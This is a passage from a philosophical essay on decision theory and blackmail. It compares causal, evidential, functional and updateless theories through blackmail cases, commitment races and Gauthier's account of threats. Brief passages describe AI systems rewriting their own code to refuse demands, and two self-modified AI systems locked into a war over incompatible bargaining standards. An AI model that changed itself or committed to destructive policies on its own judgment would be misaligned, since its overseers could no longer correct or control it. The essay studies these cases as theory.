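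Heighn argues that the victim's decision is made twice, first in the blackmailer's head, when he predicts what she will do, and later in her own. If the decision in his head is not to pay, she will almost certainly never hear from him. This explains well why the policy works, but it is less helpful to someone who has already received a letter. The letter shows that the decision in the blackmailer's head was to pay. If she now refuses, the two decisions differ and she suffers the full damage. FDT's defenders will say she should suppose that both decisions change together, but causal theorists reject that account of dependence.

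Heighn also asks which decision theory a person would want to run, given that she might meet this blackmailer. Omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that this is the wrong question. Nobody disputes that some kinds of agent are better off on average, but in omnizoid's view a decision theory should say what is rational for someone who is already in the situation and cares only about the utility she can get from her act. The same disagreement arises over Parfit's hitchhiker.

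In May 2020, a reader quoted to Schwarz a more unusual reply, from the LessWrong user dxu. Because the story never explains why the victim faces a threat, dxu argued that the person deciding could be either the real victim or a hypothetical version of her whom the blackmailer is considering. On this view, if she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is very likely hypothetical, and her refusal protects the real victim. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

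Schwarz has the stronger argument in this exchange unless the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation of his victim, as the predictor in the bomb case might. If he relies on her reputation or on how nervous she looks, he creates no simulated copy that she could be.

### A forecast from old source code

An agent can choose among whole policies and still pay a blackmailer if she counts only what her policy causes. Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless variant of CDT, in which the agent picks the policy with the best causal consequences and then follows it. She refuses to pay in their market-crash case, where her policy affects the researcher's prediction, but pays in a variant they call Retro Blackmail.

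In Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the AI system's behavior from its *original* source code. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system can modify itself to refuse all such demands. Soares and Fallenstein think it should. The researcher knows the system has this opportunity and would work out from the original code that it was going to take it, and so would never make the threat.

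A system that follows CDT declines the modification. It reasons that its choice can't affect whether the version of itself that the researcher is studying makes the modification. If that version doesn't, the virus is coming anyway, and the system would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein say that a system certain that the other version won't modify itself would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification, since being unable to pay the researcher would cost it an extra $50 million.

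Comparing whole policies by what they cause doesn't help here, for the same reason that a follower of CDT wouldn't change her procedure because of a forecast based on old information. Soares and Fallenstein think this matters for AI because anyone with a copy of a system's original code could put it in this position. A person would be in much the same position if her blackmailer had formed his opinion of her years ago.

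### A letter that only evidentialists should fear

Some extortion fails against an agent who judges each act separately. In Yudkowsky and Soares's XOR Blackmail case, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. We can assume the predictor makes no mistakes.

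An agent who follows EDT pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. But her payment doesn't remove any termites. If p is the prior probability that the house has termites, the policies have the following expected costs.

| | Termites | No termites | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
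| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | p × $1,000,000 |

Refusing is better by (1 − p) × $1,000. The difference is larger in Soares and Fallenstein's version, on which this case is based. There, the bad news is a scandal that would cost an AI system $150 million. The system gives the scandal a probability of 0.4%, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. On average, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

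In the smoking lesion problem, some evidentialists could say that an agent who knows her own desires learns nothing more from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence doesn't work here, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and expects to pay.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, for different reasons. A follower of CDT refuses because paying has no effect on the termites. If she has termites and is asked what would have happened had she paid, she says she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. Her answer supposes that the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. A follower of FDT says the predictor would not have sent the letter, but the house would still have had termites, so paying would have saved her nothing.

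The agent's policy affects which letters she gets in XOR Blackmail, as it does in Mechanical Blackmail. But in XOR Blackmail paying never prevents damage, so refusing is the best act in every situation as well as the best policy. An evidentialist who compared policies before any letter came would also refuse, provided she didn't regard her own policy as evidence about termites. Policy-level evaluation can therefore correct EDT here, while CDT already refuses. A causal theorist has something to explain only in a case like Mechanical Blackmail, where paying would prevent the harm.

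### What the result assumes

The argument for refusing when payment would prevent the harm relies on three assumptions about the blackmailer and what his victim knows.

- He can tell, before threatening anyone, who would pay and who would refuse. If he can't, then ε equals q, and refusing is the better policy only when he demands more than the damage he threatens.
- He acts on his prediction. In Mechanical Blackmail he has a reason to, because publishing the information would incriminate him as well. If he would send the threat regardless, an agent gains nothing by being disposed to refuse it.
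- She knows roughly how often he threatens refusers by mistake.

She will find the error rate hard to estimate, and a small chance that the blackmailer is careless can change which policy is better. Suppose that in Mechanical Blackmail she is 99% confident that he is careful and wrongly threatens one refuser in 10,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that he is careless and wrongly threatens one in 20. In either case, he threatens everyone who would pay. The average error rate is then 0.0599%, so refusing costs $599 on average and is the better policy. If the chance that he is careless were 2%, refusing would cost $1,098 on average and she should plan to pay.

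The letter is also evidence about the error rate. If she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the blackmailer is careless, and her policy is to refuse, receiving a letter should make her about 83% confident that the blackmailer is careless. Paying would be a much better policy against a blackmailer known to be careless, but under UDT she should still refuse, just as she should take the box with the bomb.

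The calculation also holds the blackmailer's error rate and his way of choosing victims fixed, although he might change both once he learned how his victims planned to respond.

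## Whether blackmail resistance survives a blackmailer who also chooses a policy

A blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay is following a policy, but he could instead threaten everyone and carry out the threat against anyone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this possibility from Mechanical Blackmail by stipulation. Yet they also claim that FDT gives a unified account of rationality for decision theory and game theory. To test that claim, we have to let the blackmailer choose his policy too.

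### A game between two policies

Suppose the victim's policy is either to pay or to refuse whenever a letter arrives, and the blackmailer predicts perfectly which it is. The blackmailer's policy can be selective, running the program only against people he predicts would pay, or unconditional, running it against everyone. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, using the sums from Mechanical Blackmail, with the victim's result first in each cell.

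| | Selective blackmailer | Unconditional blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim pays | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Victim refuses | 0, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |

Two policies form an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its own policy while the other's stayed fixed. If neither side randomises, this game has two equilibria. In one, the victim refuses and the blackmailer is selective. She would lose $1,000 by switching to paying, and he would lose $1 million by becoming unconditional. In the other, she pays and he is unconditional. She would lose a further $999,000 by switching to refusing, and he would gain nothing by becoming selective. Their combined payoff is zero in both equilibria, so neither can argue that the one they prefer is better for the pair.

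The victim does have an argument for refusing. Being selective earns the blackmailer as much as being unconditional if she pays, and $1 million more if she refuses, so the selective policy weakly dominates the unconditional one. If he takes her policy as given and sees any chance that she will refuse, he should be selective. If she knows that he reasons like this, she should refuse.

But he may not take her policy as given. If each can commit to a policy and let the other know, whoever commits first gets the outcome they prefer. Suppose he commits first. If he commits to being selective, she refuses and he gets nothing. If he commits to being unconditional, she pays and he gets $1,000, so he chooses the unconditional policy even though it is dominated. If she commits first, she chooses to refuse, he is selective, and she loses nothing.

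The value of a policy of refusing depends on how likely she is to receive a letter if she has that policy. That probability is 0 if the blackmailer is selective and 1 if he sends letters unconditionally. We therefore can't use policy-level evaluation to identify her best policy until we specify his, or how he would choose it in response to hers.

She also needs great confidence to refuse. As with a blackmailer's mistakes, refusing is the better policy only if the chance that he is unconditional whatever she does is below 0.1%. The blackmailer needs similar confidence to commit to being unconditional. If r is the probability that she will refuse anyway, being unconditional earns him (1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $1,000,000 in expectation, which is positive only if r is below 1/1,001. If both are cautious, she pays and he is selective, so he gets his $1,000.

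The outcome is worse if each side is confident that the other will adapt. She refuses to pay because she expects this to make him selective, and he blackmails unconditionally because he expects this to make her pay. Each loses $1 million. At least one of them had a false belief, so Yudkowsky and Soares could set the case aside, since they compare theories only where agents have accurate beliefs. But that wouldn't settle who should give way, because either equilibrium is compatible with accurate beliefs. Their footnote about choosing policies instead of acts, which they think matters only with several agents, doesn't help either, because both sides in this game already choose policies.

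*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, treats such problems as games, arguing that a predictor who responds to what an agent *would* do is another player making a best response. It turns MacAskill's Bomb into a story about ransomware. A hacker can encrypt a company's data, and the company can pay $100 to recover it or refuse and bear a large loss. The only addition to MacAskill's case is that the hacker also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted work and drawn police attention. He therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay. If he attacks a refuser by mistake, the post calls the company's loss "the price of a policy". The hacker's own loss explains why he would prefer to avoid refusers, but he could still commit to attacking them.

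The post also proposes a more cautious version of FDT. The agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. She departs from it only if she finds a process that computes the same function as her decision and she can gain by using the connection. She weights the gain by the probability that the connection is real. In Mechanical Blackmail, she would refuse only if she were more than 99.9% sure that the blackmailer's decision followed hers. An unconditional blackmailer's decision doesn't follow hers, so she falls back on CDT and pays. Paying is sensible given his policy, but a blackmailer who knows she decides this way has a reason to become unconditional.

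### Racing to commit

If the first to commit wins, both sides will want to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, examines how this can go wrong. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences, even when someone has created their options out of malice. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

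An agent commits "first" if the other side learns of her commitment before settling its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. A blackmailer who committed years ago gains nothing if his victim settles her policy without learning of his. An agent who can predict another's commitment may also give in before the other has done anything.

This creates a particular difficulty for UDT. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent with unlimited reasoning could examine them all beforehand, but a real one has to decide how long to think. More thought would improve her commitments, but it would also give other agents more time to influence her with theirs. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could commit themselves to a disaster, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see it coming. He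 had resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

He also describes two AI systems that modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Both standards are reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide $100, but Bob has no use for more than $60, and they get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same proportion of the most they could have got, so Ann gets $62.50 and Bob gets $37.50. If Ann uses the second standard and Bob uses the first, their demands add up to $112.50, and each thinks the other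 is demanding too much.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, though in 2020 he added that he considered them one of the most important things to think about. He expects advanced AI systems to be more vulnerable than people, because a system could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, also warns that AI systems might lock in incompatible demands. But it adds that commitments can help too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a system could commit to cooperating if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy, which would benefit both. In the blackmail game, conditional commitments could prevent the collision, but one side would still have to accept the outcome it likes less.

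Sometimes people solve such problems by convention. Greene describes a game from Schelling's work in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. They would win half the time by choosing at random, but a large majority say "heads" and so do much better. A well-known norm against paying blackmailers might similarly lead both sides to expect refusal. But Schelling's players don't mind which side of the coin they agree on, while a blackmailer would much prefer a norm of paying. Each side can use policy-level evaluation to decide how to respond to a norm, but not to decide which norm to have.

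The victim can make the race less dangerous by committing to refuse only occasionally. Suppose she refuses one threat in 1,000, chosen by a random device the blackmailer can't predict. If he threatens her and carries out the threat when she refuses, he loses an average of $1 (0.999 × $1,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = −$1), so he has no reason to threaten her. If he has already committed himself and threatens her anyway, she loses an average of $1,999, instead of the $1 million she would lose by always refusing. But this doesn't end the race, because once she knows he has committed, she would save an average of $999 by always paying.

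### Making threats and carrying them out

If policy-level evaluation can justify refusing to give in to a threat despite great losses, it can also justify carrying one out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) considers a defender who can prevent an extremely harmful attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a nation that knows retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world. The nation also knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back economic recovery everywhere, and perhaps destroy the human race.

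Kavka's paradoxes are moral. Forming the intention seems right, because it will probably prevent a catastrophe, but acting on it would be wrong. This conflicts with the traditional principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good person could not have such an intention, so such a person would have to corrupt himself to prevent the attack.

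The structure is the same if we consider only expected utility. Suppose an attack would reduce the defender's utility by 1,000 and retaliating would reduce it by a further 200. The chance of an attack is 10% if she is disposed not to retaliate and 1% if she is disposed to.

- Don't retaliate: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- Retaliate: 0.01 × (1,000 + 200) = 12

Retaliating is the better policy by 88. But once she has been attacked, retaliating gains her nothing and loses her another 200. Anyone who infers the rational act from the best policy still has to say that she should retaliate.

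A blackmailer can use this reasoning too. Suppose he can't tell who will refuse, and nobody would pay him if they knew he would back down. A policy of threatening everyone and carrying out every threat is still profitable if refusers are rare enough. When somebody refuses, the blackmailer should publish the secret and lose $1 million, because his policy requires it. FDT's defenders tell the victim to ignore the immediate harm of refusing, and they would have to tell the blackmailer to ignore the immediate loss from publishing.

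In Parfit's desert island case, a man who carries out his threats says he will set off a bomb unless his neighbour, who ignores threats, gives him a coconut. Each man had a good reason to acquire his disposition, but if both act as they are disposed to, they die. This doesn't show that either man chose his policy badly. The man with the bomb made the threat in a momentary lapse, and a policy can be well chosen even if it allows for some bad luck.

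### Gauthier gives up failed threats

Gauthier, whose 1986 theory judged acts by the dispositions behind them, had defended both nuclear deterrence and keeping agreements. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) treats the two differently. It begins with a story adapted from Hume, in which one farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. The neighbour knows this and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. Gauthier thinks people can't sincerely intend to do what they believe will be irrational. He concludes that a farmer who accepts a theory on which breaking his word is rational can't give this assurance, and so has to harvest alone.

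Gauthier thinks an agent should keep a commitment if she expects to do at least as well as she would have done without it. Otherwise, she should choose whatever act is now best. For example, someone may break a promise to meet a friend if he forgot that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. But keeping only the commitments that one was right to make would be too lax. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth that much to him, although the owner would have accepted $50. If buyers felt free to back out of any offer that later seemed too generous, nobody would trust their offers.

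Gauthier applies the test to a puzzle of Kavka's. A wealthy scholar will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading people's intentions, and by the morning, drinking the toxin can't affect whether you get the money. Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink it, but Gauthier thinks it is, because you end up better off than if you had never formed the intention.

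Threats do worse on this test. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share a lane to the public road. One says he will stop helping to maintain it, since the other needs the lane and will have to look after it anyway. The second farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no proper lane. Without the threat, he would have had a good lane and a larger share of the work, which he prefers to having no proper lane, so carrying out the failed threat would be irrational. Unlike an assurance, which works when the agent ends up having to keep it, a threat has already failed by the time she has to carry it out.

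Gauthier says that a rational agent therefore seems unable to make sincere threats, and admits that this is embarrassing given his earlier defence of deterrence. He then discusses policies that cover more than one occasion, so he has not ruled out every threat. But we can apply the test as it stands to the main cases in the debate.

| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result with no commitment | What the test recommends |
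|---|---|---|---|
| The hitchhiker will pay on arrival | −$1,000 | About −$990,000 | Keep it |
| The agent in Bomb will take Left | Burns to death | −$100 | Drop it |
| The victim will refuse to pay | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Drop it |
| The blackmailer will publish if she refuses | −$1,000,000 | $0 | Drop it |

The victim's resolution to refuse is defensive, but it works like a threat because she commits herself to an act that would hurt both her and the blackmailer, hoping never to have to perform it. Once the letter arrives, she can see that the resolution has failed, and by Gauthier's test she should pay. If she expects this, she can't sincerely resolve to refuse, and a blackmailer who predicts her accurately will threaten her. The revision therefore removes the resistance to blackmail that judging acts by useful dispositions had seemed to provide.

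The test in Gauthier's revised theory also restrains some blackmailers. If a blackmailer has to decide whether to publish after his victim refuses, then under this test he shouldn't publish, so he can't make the threat sincerely and she can safely refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, however, she should pay, because the program publishes automatically and he has no later decision to make. CDT gives the same advice in both cases. Gauthier's revised theory agrees with CDT about threats that have failed, though it differs about commitments that have paid off.

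The test is harder to apply to someone who has been a refuser for years. Parfit discusses an earlier version, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it has made one's life go better. Suppose 2,000 selective blackmailers would each have demanded $1,000 but left the victim alone because they knew she would refuse. She has saved $2 million. Even if she now refuses and loses $1 million, she will be better off than if she had always paid, so refusing is rational on this version. Parfit objects that past benefits are a poor reason to accept a disaster.

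We could ask instead whether the disposition is making her life go better *now*. By that test she should pay, but as Parfit pointed out, the same test would let people break promises that had already benefited them. If we keep Gauthier's 1994 test, her decision seems to depend on whether she made a single resolution about all blackmailers or a separate one about each, which is strange when a million dollars is at stake. Gauthier doesn't expect a complete solution. He concludes that because people deliberate at different times, no account of their reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make their lives go as well as possible.

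### Changing what the victim wants

Schwarz thinks we can design an agent who resists blackmail without changing her decision theory. In his example, Stormy could hurt both herself and Donald by exposing an indiscretion of his. If Donald is so proud that he would rather have them both suffer than give in, CDT tells him to refuse. Stormy can foresee this, so she has no reason to threaten him.

The same approach works in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. In Schwarz's version, the prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one of them cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. So staying silent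 is never worse for her, and CDT can recommend it.

Schwarz uses these examples to answer an argument from evolution. Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably been common in our history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured people who reason as FDT recommends. Schwarz replies that selection could also have changed what people care about. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks problems like Newcomb's practically never arise.

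This proposal removes the conflict between acts and policies. A proud victim who has received the letter refuses because she would rather be ruined than give in. But in Mechanical Blackmail, avoiding submission has to be worth more than $999,000 to her. Her pride also makes her less sensitive to the kind of blackmailer she faces. If he threatens one refuser in 20 by mistake, refusing costs $50,000 on average, and under FDT, someone who cared only about money would pay the $1,000. The proud victim still refuses. She has chosen well by her own standards, but someone who designed her to keep as much money as possible would have made her too proud.

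The blackmailer can be proud as well. If he would rather lose $1 million than let a refusal go unpunished, he does better by being unconditional than by being selective when his victim refuses. When two such people meet, she refuses, he publishes, and neither wishes they had given way. Someone still deciding whether to become proud faces the original game again, where becoming proud is one more way to commit.

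### Threats and offers

An agent could protect herself from extortion by refusing every demand, but she would also lose good bargains. For example, an object might be worth $100 to a buyer, while its owner would sell it for any price above $50. At a price of $75, each gains $25. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $51 and the seller adapts, the buyer gains $49. If the seller commits to accepting no less than $99 and the buyer adapts, the seller gains $49. If both commit, there is no sale, and they lose the $50 they could have shared. As in the blackmail game, each side wants to commit first, and both lose if neither gives way.

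*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes a similar comparison with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often turn down very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. Refusing a dollar in this game looks as wasteful as refusing to pay a blackmailer, and it can be just as useful if the proposer expects it.

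Few people would call the seller a blackmailer, though. A buyer who walks away is no worse off than before, whereas a victim who refuses is $1 million worse off than if the blackmailer had left her alone. One policy would therefore be to refuse demands only from people who would otherwise make her worse off than if she had never met them. But this policy can fail when the blackmailer gains by carrying out his threat. Suppose he could sell her secret to a newspaper for $500, at no cost to himself, and asks for $1,000 to keep quiet. He would sell it even if he were certain that she wouldn't pay, so refusing doesn't discourage him, and she should buy his silence.

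Gauthier's definition of a threat better handles the case of a blackmailer who has a buyer for the secret. He defines a threat as a commitment to an act that would leave both parties worse off. This blackmailer isn't making a threat in that sense, because he would gain from selling the secret. In Mechanical Blackmail, publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so he has a reason to avoid people who won't pay. The definition therefore picks out the demands that a reputation for refusing could discourage.

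However, it also includes some demands that seem fair. The farmer who threatens to neglect the lane only wants his neighbour to keep doing his share. If the neighbour is known to ignore all threats, the farmer will maintain the lane alone and the neighbour will use it without contributing. An agent can therefore use a policy of ignoring threats to exploit others as well as to avoid being exploited. To treat the farmer differently from the blackmailer, an agent needs a view of what each side is entitled to. Expected utility doesn't supply one, and two agents with reasonable but different views can each regard the other as the extortionist, as the example of Ann and Bob showed.

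### Whether the refuser has gained anything

The strongest argument for policy-level evaluation is that it can help the victim even if blackmailers adapt. A follower of CDT who hasn't bound herself in advance pays both selective and unconditional blackmailers, losing $1,000 each time. A victim who can tell them apart and refuses only the selective ones loses nothing to a selective blackmailer and $1,000 to an unconditional one, so she does at least as well as the follower of CDT whatever the blackmailer does.

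Blackmailers can still get her to pay by making threats regardless of how their victims would respond, but they then lose $1 million whenever someone refuses. If they can't tell who will refuse, one refuser in every 1,000 victims is enough to make this policy unprofitable. A few stubborn people can therefore protect many others who would have paid. Real blackmailers may also be unable to commit to the policy convincingly, and those who have something to lose from exposure would probably prefer an easier victim.

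Arguably, the difficulty has only moved, because a theory of rational choice applies to blackmailers too. A blackmailer who judges whole policies will ask how victims would respond to each of his, just as they ask how he would respond to theirs. Suppose he commits to blackmailing unconditionally and his victim finds out. Paying now costs her $1,000 and refusing costs $1 million. But if she is someone who pays on learning of such a commitment, she has given him a reason to make it. She faces the same problem as with the letter, which is whether to treat his policy as settled. Both of them can appeal to the value of being someone who never gives way.

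I think this second argument is right about what the theory can settle, but the victim still gains against blackmailers who can't commit or who respond only to what each victim would do. Against a blackmailer who chooses his policy by the same standard she does, her gains depend on who commits first, what convention they share and how much each is prepared to lose. FDT gives her no reason to expect these to favour her.
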